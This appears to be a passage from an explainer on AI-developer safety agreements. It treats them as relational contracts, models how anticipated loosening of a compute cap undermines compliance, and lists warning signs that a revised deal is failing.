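In economics, a *relational contract* is an informal agreement that people keep for the sake of future dealings. For example, a restaurant owner who can't put a bonus for good cooking into an enforceable contract can still promise her chef one, and she pays it because the chef would otherwise leave or stop trying.

A pledge between A and B works in the same way. The 0.8 that each needs above its fallback measures how valuable their future dealings must be. The advantage of a pledge is that the parties can adjust it in response to facts they both know but couldn't prove to a court. However, they also learn from each change what to expect next. If B agrees to looser terms whenever A complains, A will complain more often, and both will doubt that the current terms will last.

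That doubt can end an agreement before anyone changes it. Suppose A and B comply under the equal split, but think there is a probability *g* that the next review will loosen the cap so much that it is worth no more than racing. Complying is then worth:

(3.2 + 3*g*)/(0.4 + 0.6*g*)

Breaking the cap is still worth 7.4 if the agreement then lapses, and complying is worth less once *g* exceeds one in six. Both developers may still prefer today's cap to a race, but neither expects to benefit from it for long enough to justify giving up the gain from cheating.

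Loosening an agreement doesn't always have this effect. After C arrived, A and B replaced a pause that neither would have kept with a cap that both would keep. The damage comes from changes made in response to pressure instead of evidence. Anthropic may have had a good reason for each step away from its policy's promise to pause, but a competitor would reasonably expect more such steps.

Parties can discourage developers from treating each review as a chance to ask for weaker commitments. They can publish the evidence for each change, require the developer that requested it to give something up in return, and restore the old terms automatically after a fixed time unless the parties renew the exception. They should also tighten the terms when the evidence calls for it.

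### Warning signs that a revised deal is failing

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so a party that notices one should ask the monitor to investigate before retaliating. Mistaken retaliation can start the imitation that Fernández Domingos and Han observed.

- One party's fallback has improved, perhaps because of a new model, more money or more chips, but its share hasn't changed.
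- The monitor's reports arrive later, cover less or leave out sites that it used to inspect.
- The parties let a confirmed violation pass, or start bargaining over the penalty after the event.
- A developer that has fallen behind begins to copy a rival's doubtful conduct.
- Requests for looser terms become more frequent and come with less evidence, and no exception ever expires.
- Nobody complains about an apparent breach. In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, players who often cheated were much less likely to object when someone cheated them, at 42% against 80% for the honest players.
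- Deadlines slip, or firm promises turn into aims. The White House accord's date for board reviews is already only an aim, according to CNA.
- A party buys chips that it can't use under the cap, or stops planning for the period after the agreement is due for renewal.
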